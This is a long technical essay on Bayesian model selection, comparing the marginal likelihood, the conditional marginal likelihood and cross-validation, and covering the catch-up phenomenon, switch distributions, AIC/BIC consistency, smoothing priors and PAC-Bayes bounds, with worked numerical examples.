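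The post also argues that with enough data the scores will rank models in the same order, because the early terms' share of the average shrinks towards zero, though a neural network may need a vast amount of data. This is true when the models end with different predictive accuracy, but not when they end with the same accuracy, as a true model and a larger one containing it do. In that case, the full score increasingly favours the smaller model as the data grows, while a score that leaves out the terms from a fixed initial share of the data continues to choose the larger one some of the time.

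The ICLR Blogposts article recommends a conditional score for models that keep learning in use, such as a language model that adapts to examples in its prompt, because they make a series of predictions from a growing record. Most models stop learning once they are deployed, and for those it recommends scoring predictions from a fixed amount of training data, as cross-validation does. On this view, Lotfi and colleagues' argument also applies to their own score, the conditional marginal likelihood, because it still adds up predictions made at different stages of learning, while the user will rely only on predictions from the last stage.

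## The case for judging by held-out prediction alone

In a 2024 ICLR Blogposts article, Andreas Kirsch argues that the right score depends on which predictions people will use. If they fix the model after training, only the last point of its learning curve measures those predictions, but if the model keeps learning, a stretch of the curve does.

Kirsch argues that Occam's razor does not single out the full sum, though the sum's defenders appeal to it. The razor favours the shortest description of the data, which for one observation means the lowest log loss. For many observations, an analyst could add up the log losses of successive predictions, average the log losses of separate predictions from one fixed state of the model, or take the median, which outliers affect less. Kirsch considers such scores equally valid readings of the razor.

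### How soon each score finds the better predictor

The earlier comparison between a model that fixes a normal mean at 0 and one that learns it shows how much the choice of score can matter. When the true mean μ is 0.1, the learning model predicts better once it has seen about 100 observations. With a flat prior and a cut-off of m, its total expected log loss over terms m + 1 to n exceeds the fixed model's by ½ ln(n/m) − (n − m)μ²/2. The table gives the record length at which each score, averaged over data sets, starts to favour the learning model.

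| Score | Record length at which it starts to favour the learning model |
|---|---|
| Sum of all terms after the first | about 650 |
| Sum of the last half of the terms | about 139 |
| Sum of the last fifth of the terms | about 112 |
| Validation, training on half the record | 200 |
| Validation, training on four-fifths | 125 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 101 |

A user with 300 observations who plans to stop updating the model should choose the learning model, which every score except the first ranks higher. The validation scores change later than the conditional scores with the same split because they measure a model trained on only part of the record, while the conditional scores also include predictions made after further learning. Kirsch's argument therefore supports cross-validation with small held-out sets more strongly than a single large split. The wrong choice does little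 harm in this example, since even at 650 observations the fixed model is worse by only 0.004 nats per prediction.

In an earlier poster, *Bayesian Model Selection*, Kirsch (2023) attributes such disagreements to two causes: misspecification, which limits how good a model's predictions can become, and conflict between the prior and the data, which makes its early predictions poor. If the same model is worse on both counts, all the scores rank it lower. If one model predicts better at first but has a worse limit, as the fixed-mean model does here, the learning curves cross and the scores can disagree.

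### Joint and separate prediction

A validation score measures how well a model predicts each held-out observation separately, from the training data alone. The conditional marginal likelihood can use the same split, but it scores the held-out observations jointly, updating the posterior after each one.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1. After training, the posterior gives each value a weight of one half, as it would if the two values started with equal weights and the training tosses contained as many heads as tails. The model then gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. If it predicts the next two tosses separately, two heads have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it predicts them jointly, they have probability

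½ (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41.

The sequential calculation gives the same answer. The first head has probability 0.5, and it raises the weight on a heads probability of 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.9. The second head then has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the probability of both heads is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

Joint prediction can also lower the score. Lotfi and colleagues give an example with the same numbers that corresponds to tossing a head and then a tail. Predicting the two tosses separately still gives a probability of 0.25, but predicting them jointly gives 0.09, because the head makes a tail less probable.

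A rival model that fixes the probability of heads at 0.5 also gives any two tosses a probability of 0.25. It gets the same validation score as the two-value model, and a person who fixes both models after training will get the same predictions from them. Their conditional scores can differ, however. If the next 100 tosses contain 90 heads, the two-value model scores −33.2 nats jointly, while the fixed model scores −69.3. The whole difference comes from learning within the block, so only someone who lets the model keep learning will benefit from it.

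The distinction between joint and separate prediction matters less when a model has little left to learn. Suppose a model of a normal mean with a flat prior trains on 80 observations and predicts another 20. Its expected excess loss over the true distribution is 0.112 nats if it predicts the block jointly and 0.124 if it predicts the observations separately. If it trains on 10 and predicts 90, the figures are 1.15 and 4.29. A late cut-off makes the two scores nearly equal for a simple model like this. A neural network may still have much to learn after training on most of its data, so its two scores may differ even with a late cut-off.

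### A regression in which the scores fail

Kirsch tested the scores on a linear regression with 64 features, using up to 500 observations for training and another 500 for validation. The target was a noiseless weighted sum of the features, with the true coefficients drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2. The three models used different combinations of prior width and assumed noise. All three were misspecified, because they assumed noise when there was none, and their priors conflicted with the coefficients to different degrees. Kirsch computed each score for training sets of increasing size, in five trials with different splits.

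The full marginal likelihood did not identify the model that predicted best. The conditional score computed by training on half of the available data and scoring the other half identified it only after roughly 400 observations, about four-fifths of the total. Kirsch also varied the cut-off and the amount of data separately, and the selected model changed with each.

Just before 400 observations, the half-data score favoured the wrong model. It then covered predictions made after roughly 200 to 400 observations, so the eventual winner must still have been behind on some of those predictions, although the regression had only 64 coefficients to learn. The number of parameters would have been a poor guide to when the early terms ended.

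This test is unusual because the data contain no noise. A model that assumes noise with standard deviation σ cannot score more than −½ ln(2πσ²) nats on an observation, however accurately it learns the coefficients. This limit is −0.92 nats for σ = 1 and 1.38 for σ = 0.1. With enough data, the ranking therefore depends mainly on which model assumes the least noise. The experiment shows that a late block can mislead in a simple regression, but not how often this happens with ordinary data.

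Kirsch concludes that all the scores in the article can fail to predict generalisation, including those closest to cross-validation. A validation score can also be wrong, if the held-out set is small or if later training on more data changes the ranking. But it at least estimates the right quantity for a model that won't be trained further.

### The Laplace approximation

For neural networks, analysts also have to separate the merits of a score from the errors in computing it. They cannot judge a network by its fit to the training data alone. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that even a two-layer network can represent any function of the training sample once it has more parameters than observations. The marginal likelihood would penalise a network that could fit almost anything, but nobody can exactly compute the average over millions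 of weights that it requires.

The Laplace approximation replaces this average with a calculation around one good setting of the weights, ŵ. It treats the posterior there as a normal distribution, whose width depends on how sharply the loss curves upwards. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The number λ is the prior precision, and a small λ means a vague prior. The approximate log marginal likelihood is

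log p(y | ŵ) − (λ/2)‖ŵ‖² − ½ [ln(1 + h₁/λ) + … + ln(1 + h_d/λ)],

where hᵢ is the curvature of the training loss in direction i and d is the number of weights. The first part measures fit, the second penalises large weights, and the third penalises every direction that the data determine more precisely than the prior does.

Lowering λ from 100 to 0.001 adds about 5.8 nats to the third part for each direction with curvature far above 100. For 10,000 such directions, the total is about 58,000 nats. Larger networks usually have more directions to penalise, so a vague prior can lower their approximate scores far more than those of smaller networks.

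An exact marginal likelihood also penalises vague priors, as the example of a normal mean showed. The Laplace approximation adds its own error when several separate regions of the weights fit the data. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each observation is normal with mean sin w and variance 1, and w has a uniform prior from −α to α. Because the sine repeats, a wider prior includes more good values of w as well as more bad ones, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The approximation counts only one region of good values. The prior density there is 1/(2α), so each doubling of α halves the estimate, lowering its logarithm by 0.69 nats.

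### The image classifiers

In 2021, Alexander Immer and co-workers proposed ranking neural networks by their approximate marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues recreated that work with 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The classifiers were plain convolutional networks and residual networks, which add shortcuts between layers, and they varied in depth and width. Lotfi and colleagues trained each network for 250 passes through the data and compared its approximate marginal likelihood with its accuracy on test images.

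They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. At a prior precision of 100, the approximate full score correlated positively with test accuracy. As they lowered the precision, the correlation became increasingly negative, although accuracy changed little. The conditional score correlated positively with accuracy at every precision they tried.

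Tuning the prior on the full score improved the correlation, but the result depended on the number of settings tuned. With one precision for the whole network, the correlation on CIFAR-100 was positive for the residual networks but negative for the plain convolutional ones. With a separate precision for each layer, it was positive. Lotfi and colleagues object that the theory of the marginal likelihood gives no reason to tune by layer, and that tuning a separate prior for every weight would break the correlation again.

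They also trained six well-known architectures on between 250 and 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. The approximate full score correlated positively with the test log score for small training sets and negatively for large ones, while the conditional score correlated positively throughout. This resembles the exact Fourier regression, in which the full score was higher for the better model on short and very long records but not in between. However, the approximate full score also fell sharply as the number of parameters increased, so the resemblance does not show that the two results have the same cause.

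The two scores differed in how they were computed as well as in which terms they included. Lotfi and colleagues computed the full score from the formula above, which depends directly on the number of weights. For the conditional score, they trained on 80% of the data, drew 20 sets of weights from an approximate posterior, and scored the predictions on another 15%. They used the remaining 5% to rescale the posterior so that its averaged predictions were accurate, usually multiplying its variance by a factor of 0.001 to 0.1. The conditional score could therefore have performed better because it left out the early terms, because it avoided an error that grows with the number of weights, or both.

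### The error and its correction

Kirsch found that the first public version of the paper had not computed the conditional marginal likelihood for these classifiers. Write w₁, …, w_K for the draws from the posterior. For each draw, the correct estimate multiplies the probabilities of all the held-out labels, and it then averages the products over the draws:

log { (1/K) [p(block | w₁) + … + p(block | w_K)] }.

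The code instead averaged the K probabilities for each image, took the logarithm, and averaged over the images, which gives the validation score of the averaged predictions. In the two-coin example, this corresponds to 0.25 rather than 0.41. Kirsch considered the positive correlation unsurprising, since the validation score of a network trained on 80% of the data should predict the accuracy of the same network trained on all of it.

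In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues thanked Kirsch for finding the error and reran the experiment with the correct formula. They said the error had affected one panel of one figure and that the new results were qualitatively the same. They also pointed out that almost all their other experiments, including the Fourier regression, the Gaussian processes and the deep kernel models, used exact scores. The Fourier result shows that an exact full score can favour the worse predictor, regardless of the image classifier results.

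Lotfi and colleagues then argued that the conditional score had an advantage over validation loss because it correlated better with test accuracy. Kirsch objected that their new validation loss came from a single trained network, while the test accuracy came from predictions averaged over 20 draws. Judging by the plots, the single-network loss was more than one nat per image worse than the averaged validation loss in the first version. Lotfi and colleagues had computed that averaged loss by mistake, but it correlated very well with test accuracy.

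Kirsch's argument from use favours the averaged validation loss here, because someone who will deploy averaged predictions should validate averaged predictions. In a later version of their paper, Lotfi and colleagues report that the conditional score correlated better with accuracy than the single-network validation loss did, but only about as well as the averaged validation loss. They suggest that averaging helps by making the predictions less overconfident.

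### What the corrected estimate measured

Kirsch overlaid the corrected conditional scores on the single-network validation losses and found that the two almost coincided for the plain convolutional networks. Kirsch suggested that either the networks had little left to learn from the held-out images or the estimate failed to capture that learning.

The formula makes the second explanation plausible. The average of K products lies between the largest product divided by K and the largest product itself. With 20 draws, the estimate is therefore at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, below the log score of the best draw on the whole block. A block of 15% of CIFAR's 50,000 training images contains 7,500 images, so the gap is at most 0.0004 nats per image, and the estimate is almost exactly the score of the best single draw.

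A large reduction in the posterior's variance would put all the draws close to the trained network, and that score would then be close to the network's own validation score. The score also lacks the benefit of averaging predictions, which is probably why Kirsch found it about half a nat per image worse than the averaged validation score for these networks. Lotfi and colleagues say the rescaled posterior did not collapse onto the trained network, but even widely spread draws would score well only if one of them predicted thousands of new images well.

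Lotfi and colleagues increased the number of draws from 20 to 100 and found a similar correlation, which they took as evidence that 20 were enough. This check is weak because the estimate still depends almost entirely on the best draw, and 100 draws may include none resembling a network trained on the extra images. Kirsch mentions earlier experiments on handwritten digits in which even 10,000 draws, made by randomly switching off parts of a network, did not adapt well to new data.

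In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues replaced the Laplace approximation with a Monte Carlo method that samples from the posterior. The conditional score again agreed with test accuracy, except for the largest networks, whose probabilities were badly calibrated. This makes it less likely that the agreement came from the Laplace approximation. But the experiment did not test the exact full score, which is much harder to estimate by sampling.

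The classifier experiments therefore give good evidence against ranking networks by the Laplace estimate with an arbitrary vague prior, but they do not show how the exact marginal likelihood would rank the 25 networks. Lotfi and colleagues expect that the exact value could also choose badly on data sets of this size, because of the early terms. They say they proposed the conditional score as a small improvement to the marginal likelihood, not as a replacement for cross-validation. Kirsch doubts that their estimates measured joint prediction well enough to show when the conditional score would be more useful than averaged validation, but acknowledges that testing this was not the paper's aim.

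### The cost of held-out data

Validation uses data that could have trained the model. Kirsch suggests ways to hold back less of it. If a network sees each example only once, as large language models often do, its loss on each new batch is a held-out score. Averaging the losses on the last few batches estimates performance near the end of training without setting any data aside. If training requires several passes, the analyst can withhold one part of the data until the last pass, record the loss on it, and then train on it. Repeating this with a different part each time gives a validation score and a set of networks that have all trained on the full data.

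Tuning many settings is harder. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six settings means training a million models, even before repeating the process across splits. Lotfi and colleagues see an advantage in the marginal likelihood because an analyst can calculate how it changes with each setting and adjust thousands of settings together. But they tuned their deep kernel models on the conditional score in the same way, so the difficulty comes from searching a grid of settings rather than from scoring held-out data.

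Held-out prediction is also a poor guide to some questions about structure. Principal component analysis summarises many measurements with fewer underlying dimensions. Maximum likelihood always chooses the largest number of dimensions available. Lotfi and colleagues cite work by Tom Minka in which the marginal likelihood finds the true number with enough data, and they describe cross-validation for this problem as cumbersome and inaccurate. An unnecessary dimension hardly lowers the scores of late predictions, as with the quadratic's extra coefficient in Fong and Holmes's regression.

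### A guarantee from the training data

The marginal likelihood can also give a guarantee about new data without a held-out set. The result belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's expected loss using its performance on the training data and the distance between its prior and posterior. Lotfi and colleagues cite a version by Pascal Germain and others. If the log loss always lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, the expected loss of a random draw from the posterior is at most

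a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) × {1 − e^a [δ p(y₁, …, yₙ)]^(1/n)}.

A higher marginal likelihood lowers the limit. The formula takes the nth root of the marginal likelihood, so it depends on the average predictive term. A fixed loss in the early terms therefore has a smaller effect as n grows.

For the coin whose probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, the loss lies between 0.105 and 2.303 nats. With equal prior weights and a record of 360 heads and 40 tails, the 95% limit is 0.61 nats. This is below the 0.69 nats from predicting every toss at even odds, but well above the expected loss of 0.33 nats if the true probability of heads is 0.9. A held-out test can give a tighter limit. If the analyst sets aside 80 tosses and 8 are tails, the usual normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% limit of about 0.45 nats.

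The guarantee requires the analyst to choose the model and prior before seeing the data. To compare k models at the same overall confidence, the analyst must divide δ by k, which raises the limit. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer applies if the analyst instead tunes continuous settings on the marginal likelihood.

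## Do poor early terms show a fault in the prior?

If a model predicts badly at first and well later, an analyst can respond in three ways. Lotfi et al. and Kirsch would give the early predictions less weight in the score, or none. Someone who treats the prior as part of the model would keep the full score and look for a better prior. The analyst can also keep both the score and the prior, and change how the models are combined. The right choice depends on why the early predictions were poor.

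### The catch-up phenomenon

Suppose a simple model predicts better on short records and a larger one predicts better on long records. The simple model's lead in log marginal likelihood is the larger model's total log loss minus the simple model's. This lead grows while the simple model is predicting better and shrinks once the larger one is. The Bayes factor depends only on the lead, so it still favours the simple model after the larger one starts predicting better, until the lead has fallen to zero. Erven, Rooij and Grünwald (2007) named this delay the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster in Bayesian Model Selection and Model Averaging*.

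Weighting the models' predictions by posterior probability does not remove the delay, because the odds grow exponentially with the height of the curve. A lead of 20 nats gives odds of almost 500 million to one, so the Bayesian average is practically the same as the simple model's prediction.

In their later paper, van Erven and colleagues illustrate the delay with the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A first-order Markov model predicts each character from the one before it, and a second-order model uses the two before it. The book contains 84 distinct characters, so the first-order model has 84 × 83 = 6,972 free parameters and the second-order model has 585,648. Both models had uniform priors. After 26,000 characters, the first-order model led by about 7,200 bits. The second-order model then predicted better by about 0.2 bits per character on average, but its total caught up only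 near character 58,000, so the Bayesian average followed the worse predictor for 32,000 characters.

### The delay with one extra parameter

A smaller delay can occur even when the larger model is true and has only one extra parameter. In the earlier example, one model fixes a normal mean at 0 and another learns it. With a true mean μ of 0.1 and constants ignored, the learning model predicts better after observation 100, where its expected deficit peaks at ½ ln 100 − ½ = 1.80 nats, but it leads in total only from about observation 648. In between, the Bayesian average tends to follow the fixed-mean model. (The preprint by van Erven and colleagues swaps the two models in its closing sentence on this example.)

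The constants depend on the prior. If the learning model has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance t², the fixed-mean model's exact expected lead is

½ ln(1 + nt²) − ½(1 + nμ²) · nt²/(1 + nt²).

| Prior width t | Observations before the learning model predicts better | Its average deficit after 100 observations, in nats | Observations before it leads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | none (leads by 0.15) | 0 |
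| 1 | 98 | 1.32 | about 530 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.91 | about 1,560 |

Widening the prior from t = 1 to t = 100 hardly changes when the learning model becomes the better predictor, but it almost triples the number of observations the model needs to take the lead in total score. With t = 0.1 there is no delay. When t equals μ, the second part of the formula is nμ²/2, which always exceeds ½ ln(1 + nμ²), so the learning model leads on average from the first observation.

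However, an analyst would need to know roughly how large the mean is to choose t = 0.1. If the mean were 1, that prior would score 22.8 nats lower on average over 100 observations than a prior with t = 1. A compromise is to mix priors with widths of 0.1, 1 and 10 in equal weights. The mixture's log marginal likelihood is at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, below that of the best of the three. With a true mean of 0.1, the learning model would then move ahead on average by about observation 376 at the latest. This is sooner than with t = 1, but some delay may remain because the model also has to learn the scale.

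### The switch distribution

Van Erven and colleagues keep the priors within each model and change how the models are combined. Ordinary averaging puts all its prior weight on the assumption that one model predicts best at every sample size. Their switch distribution also gives weight to sequences of models. One such sequence uses the first-order Markov model for the first 26,000 characters of *Alice* and the second-order model afterwards. By the switch, the second-order model has already learned from all the earlier text.

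Each sequence s specifies which model makes each prediction, and multiplying those predictions gives the probability q(y₁, …, yₙ | s). The switch distribution averages these probabilities using a prior π(s):

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ π(s) q(y₁, …, yₙ | s).

In their standard prior, a sequence with m segments gets weight 2⁻ᵐ, a first switch at observation t gets weight 1/(t(t − 1)), and each model is equally likely to fill each segment. Bayes' rule updates the weights of the sequences after each observation. A model's probability is then the total weight of the sequences that use it next. The analyst can average the models' next predictions, weighted by these probabilities, or select the most probable model.

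The sequence that switches at character 26,001 has a prior weight of about 2⁻³³. The switch distribution's total log loss is therefore at most about 33 bits more than that sequence's loss, which is about 7,200 bits less than the second-order model's. The analyst does not need to know the switching point, because the sum includes every possible one. Even when switching does not help, the loss is at most one bit more than that of ordinary averaging, because half the prior weight is on sequences with no switch.

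The number of sequences grows exponentially, but a short calculation gives their sum. The analyst keeps one weight per model, multiplies it by the probability that model gave to the latest observation, and then moves a small share of that weight to the other models. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) sets that share to 1/t at observation t. The second-order model would therefore have about 1/26,000 of the weight at character 26,000, compared with about 2⁻⁷²⁰⁰ under ordinary averaging, so it could recover quickly.

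Switching is less useful when the deficit is small. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (van der Pas and Grünwald, 2014) uses a simpler version that switches once, from the smaller model to the larger, at observation 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A switch at observation 2ⁱ has prior weight 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)). In the normal-mean example, a switch at observation 128 has a weight of 1/72, which lowers the log score by 4.3 nats, more than the 1.80 nats the learning model had lost by observation 100. But this penalty grows only like 2 ln ln n, while the deficit from one extra parameter grows like ½ ln n, so switching becomes worthwhile on very long records, and much sooner when there are hundreds of extra parameters.

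### Consistency and the AIC-BIC dilemma

The catch-up phenomenon helps explain a long dispute over two rules for choosing models. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts the number of parameters, d, from the log likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts (d/2) ln n instead, where n is the number of observations. The result approximates the log marginal likelihood of a regular model. A method is consistent if its probability of selecting the true model tends to one as data accumulate. BIC and Bayes factors are typically consistent, while AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation often are not but tend to select models that predict better.

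For a normal mean, with z = √n ȳ as before, AIC selects the model with a free mean when z² exceeds 2, and BIC selects it when z² exceeds ln n. Leave-one-out cross-validation behaves like AIC when n is large. Dropping one observation hardly changes the fitted mean, so the total penalty for estimating an unnecessary mean stays near one nat as n grows. The apparent gain from fitting noise, z²/2, does not shrink either. If the true mean is 0, z² exceeds 2 in 15.7% of data sets at every sample size, so more data do not eliminate the error of selecting the free mean.

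| Observations | AIC frees the mean, true mean 0 | BIC frees the mean, true mean 0 | AIC frees the mean, true mean 0.1 | BIC frees the mean, true mean 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 3.2% | 35% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.9% | 96% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |

BIC's rising threshold removes the useless parameter but delays detection of a small real effect. With 10,000 observations, BIC fixes the mean at 0 whenever the average is within 0.03 of 0. If the true mean is close to that limit, fixing it at 0 gives an expected excess loss of about (ln n)/(2n) per prediction, which is about 9 times the loss of about 1/(2n) from learning it.

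Any consistent method has a similar weakness. To stop adding useless parameters, it must require ever stronger evidence, so it is likely to miss a range of real effects. Van der Pas and Grünwald cite a 2005 proof by Yuhong Yang that no consistent method can achieve the best worst-case rate of prediction error, which is 1/n here. Bayes factors miss this rate by a factor of about ln n. Van Erven and colleagues had already proved that switching is consistent, and van der Pas and Grünwald showed that their version misses the best rate by only about ln ln n when one model is a special case of the other. For 10,000 observations, these factors are 9.2 and 2.2, ignoring constants.

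Van Erven and colleagues avoid Yang's limit by measuring cumulative risk, their term for the expected regret against the true source. If the true source belongs to one of a few regular models, ordinary Bayesian averaging already achieves the best growth rate for cumulative risk. Switching can help more when no model on the list contains the true source, as when polynomials approximate a curve that is not a polynomial. The best degree then keeps rising as the data grow, and each rise can cause a new delay.

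For independent observations in such problems, they proved that the worst-case cumulative risk of one version of the switch distribution grows no faster than that of any method that selects one model at a time, including AIC. The proof allows the number of models to grow at most polynomially with n. It also needs extra "frozen" predictors that stop learning at set times, because a model's expected loss can temporarily rise as data are added. These predictors slow the computation by a factor of about n. A faster version has the same guarantee only up to a constant factor. The basic version, used on *Alice*, has no general guarantee of this kind. A separate theorem shows that all three versions are consistent under mild conditions when the models make Bayesian predictions, except for true parameter values in a set with zero prior probability.

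In a simulation by van Erven and colleagues, the true curve was a cubic, and the models were polynomials of degree 0 to 6. AIC had the lowest total excess loss after 1,000 observations, followed by the fast and basic versions of switching, the slow version, and then BIC and Bayesian averaging. But AIC often selected too high a degree even with plenty of data, and it predicted worst over roughly the first 100 observations. When the true curve was a step function, which no polynomial matches, BIC and Bayesian averaging fell much further behind. But all the models had flat priors on their coefficients, so the simulation doesn't show whether better priors would have removed the delay.

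### Murray's smoothed model

Iain Murray, a machine-learning researcher at Edinburgh, tested that possibility on the *Alice* text. In *Discussion on the paper*, he points out that the delay persists even with artificial text generated by a second-order Markov model whose statistics match English. The second-order model then contains the true source, so a missing parameter setting cannot explain the delay. Murray attributes it to the uniform prior, which prevents the model from applying what it learned in one context to another.

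The uniform prior has the same effect as having seen every character once after every possible pair. For 84 characters, this amounts to 84³ = 592,704 imaginary observations, about three and a half times the length of the book. The first-order model starts with only 84² = 7,056. If the pair "th" has occurred ten times, each time followed by "e", the uniform-prior model still gives "e" a probability of only 11/94, or 12%, the next time "th" appears.

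Language models avoid this by smoothing, which mixes the counts for a long context with predictions from shorter ones. In the Witten–Bell method, the weight on the shorter context is T/(N + T), where N is the number of times the long context has occurred and T is the number of different characters that have followed it. If "th" has occurred ten times, always followed by "e", the weight is 1/11, so "e" has a probability of at least 10/11, or about 91%.

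Murray ran a second-order model with this smoothing on *Alice*. After the first few characters, its cumulative predictions were better than those of either original model, so the catch-up phenomenon disappeared. By the end of the graph, halfway through the book, it also beat the switch distribution by about 50,000 bits, or about 0.6 bits per character. This was roughly seven times what switching had saved. Most of the possible improvement therefore came from changing how the larger model learned, and very little from choosing when to switch to it.

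Witten–Bell smoothing is a prediction rule, so the experiment did not directly compare two priors. Murray connects the rule to priors by noting that a similar one, interpolated Kneser–Ney smoothing, approximates inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model. Such a model learns how its parameters are related and uses data from one context to improve predictions in another. Murray claims more broadly that the phenomenon indicates a prior that uses data inefficiently, but concedes that it may be hard to avoid in less well-studied applications.

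### Is switching Bayesian?

Christian Robert and Nicolas Chopin raise a different objection. They agree that complex models often need more data before they overtake simpler ones, and they show the same pattern in Bayes factors for three models of financial volatility. But they argue that switching is not properly Bayesian, because each model learns from all the data, including the part that another model predicted. In a true change-point model, the source of the data changes at some moment, and each segment's model learns only from that segment. They compare switching to using the data twice, and find the frozen predictors hard to defend as models.

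Each prediction in a switching sequence depends only on earlier observations, so the product of the predictions is a valid probability for the whole record, and averaging over sequences follows the usual rules. The score therefore does not reward a model for data it has already seen. The objection that switching uses the data twice is stronger as a complaint about what the prior means. Van der Pas and Grünwald say explicitly that an analyst who uses switching need not believe that the source changed. The prior on switching times therefore describes which model is likely to predict well at each sample size, rather than a belief about how the data arose.

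Switching models partway through makes the total depend on the order of the data. Suppose an analyst uses the fair-coin model for two tosses and then the uniform-prior model. The sequence HHTH has probability ½ × ½ × ¼ × ⅗ = 0.0375, while THHH has probability ½ × ½ × ½ × ⅗ = 0.075. Either model used throughout gives the two sequences equal probability. Someone who regards the tosses as exchangeable could not accept the combined model as a description of the coin, but could still use it to forecast.

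### Whether a better prior is available

Murray had the advantage of decades of research on text. Statisticians estimating a smooth curve of unknown smoothness have found good priors harder to design. Van Erven and colleagues cite a study in which a prior over degrees of smoothness slowed learning by a logarithmic factor relative to the best possible rate. They interpret this as a case of the catch-up phenomenon, because the prior favoured models that were too simple. A prior that depended on the sample size removed the factor, but such a prior is awkward to use while data are still arriving.

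Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Rate exact Bayesian adaptation with modified block priors*, achieved the exact rate with a prior that depends on neither the smoothness nor the sample size. They write the curve as a sum of waves, group the frequencies into blocks of increasing size, and give each block its own unknown variance. One can then estimate from the data how quickly the waves shrink as frequency rises, whereas Lotfi and colleagues built that information into their corrected Fourier prior. The logarithmic delay is therefore not inherent in Bayesian inference. But Gao and Zhou say that designing such a prior is the major difficulty, and for regression they had to assume a known limit on the size of the curve. *A Theoretical Framework for Bayesian Nonparametric Regression* (2017) later removed that restriction. These results concern rates with many observations, so they do not show how well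 the priors predict from the first hundred.

In one text compression experiment, a better prior over model size did not remove all the benefit of switching. The experiment used context tree weighting, which averages over models that use different numbers of earlier symbols, so it can rely on short contexts until it has enough data for long ones. Veness and colleagues replaced its averaging steps with switching and compared the two methods on 18 standard files. Switching made the compressed files up to 7% smaller in 14 cases and slightly larger in the other four. However, DEPLUMP, a compressor based on a hierarchical Bayesian model of text, did slightly better than their best switching method, with 1.89 bits per byte against 1.93.

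For neural networks, no one knows how to write down a prior that reliably gives good early predictions. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) retrained networks as they revealed more CIFAR-10 labels, and measured each network's total log loss. Their best network predicted new labels better than uniform guessing after about 1,000 images, but its total loss stayed above that of guessing until 5,000 images. Its total over all 50,000 images was 45,300 bits. Switching between guessing, a small network and two versions of the large one reduced the total to 34,600 bits.

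They obtained almost the same total, 34,900 bits, by switching between copies of a single network trained for different lengths of time. The large network therefore did poorly on small samples because its training procedure overfitted them, not because it was too big, and stopping earlier removed most of the loss. This resembles Murray's result, since changing how the larger model learned helped nearly as much as adding smaller models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, switching made almost no difference.

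Blier and Ollivier also tried normal priors of different widths in an approximate Bayesian method and found similar results. This is only weak evidence that the prior does not matter, because the method's best total on CIFAR-10 was 89,000 bits, and errors in the approximation may have hidden any effect. Changing the width also leaves the weights independent, so it could not provide the kind of sharing between parameters that helped on *Alice*.

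### Testing the prior in a given case

The size of the early deficit is evidence about the prior. Suppose the data come from the larger model, with parameters drawn from its prior. Then the ratio of the simple model's marginal likelihood to the larger model's has an average of at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds eᶜ with probability at most e⁻ᶜ, so the simple model has at most that chance of leading by more than c nats. Van der Pas and Grünwald explain that, for a single fixed hypothesis such as this one, the limit holds even if the analyst looks at the data before deciding when to stop.

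A lead of 7,200 bits on *Alice* therefore has a probability of at most 2⁻⁷²⁰⁰ under the second-order model with its uniform prior, so it would be unreasonable to keep that combination as a description of the text. In the normal-mean example, the average deficit of 5.91 nats at t = 100 corresponds to an upper limit of 0.3% on the probability, which is fairly strong evidence against the prior. The deficit of 1.32 nats at t = 1 corresponds to a limit of 27%, which gives little reason to change the prior. A modest early loss is normal when learning a parameter, even with a reasonable prior.

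A large deficit shows that something in the model is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the prior or the family of distributions. To find out, the analyst can keep the family, replace the prior and repeat the comparison. The new prior must come from knowledge of the subject or from other data, because tuning it on the same record would improve the early terms without providing a fair test. If the deficit disappears, the old prior was at fault.

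If some of the delay remains, the analyst can let the switch distribution choose between the simple model and the larger model with its new prior, and compare its total with the larger model's alone. A gain of only a few bits from switching would mean that the new prior had removed nearly all the delay. A large gain would mean that the larger model still learns too slowly for short records. An analyst with no better prior could then use switching for forecasts that start immediately, or a score based on late terms for a model that will be used only after training.

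## Does learning quickly predict good final performance?

Scoring a model only on its late terms makes sense if the early terms add nothing to what the late ones show about its final performance. If models that learn quickly also tended to finish best, the early terms would be useful even for a model used only after training. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) argue for part of this link in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*. They define training speed as the number of data points a model needs to form an accurate posterior, and claim that models that train faster have a higher marginal likelihood. They also conjecture that summed training losses predict how well a neural network generalises.

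### Estimating the total from training losses

Computing each predictive term exactly requires averaging over the whole posterior. Lyle and colleagues instead draw a single parameter value θ from the posterior given the earlier observations, and score the next observation with log p(yᵢ | θ). The expected sum of these scores, L, can't exceed the log marginal likelihood, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average.

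Bayes' rule gives the size of the gap. It implies that

p(yᵢ | θ) = p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) × p(θ | y₁, …, yᵢ) / p(θ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

If we take logarithms and average over the earlier posterior, we find that each score is lower than the exact predictive term by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior before observation i to the posterior after it. The total gap is the sum of these divergences. Lyle and colleagues interpret each divergence as the information that the observation provides about the parameters.

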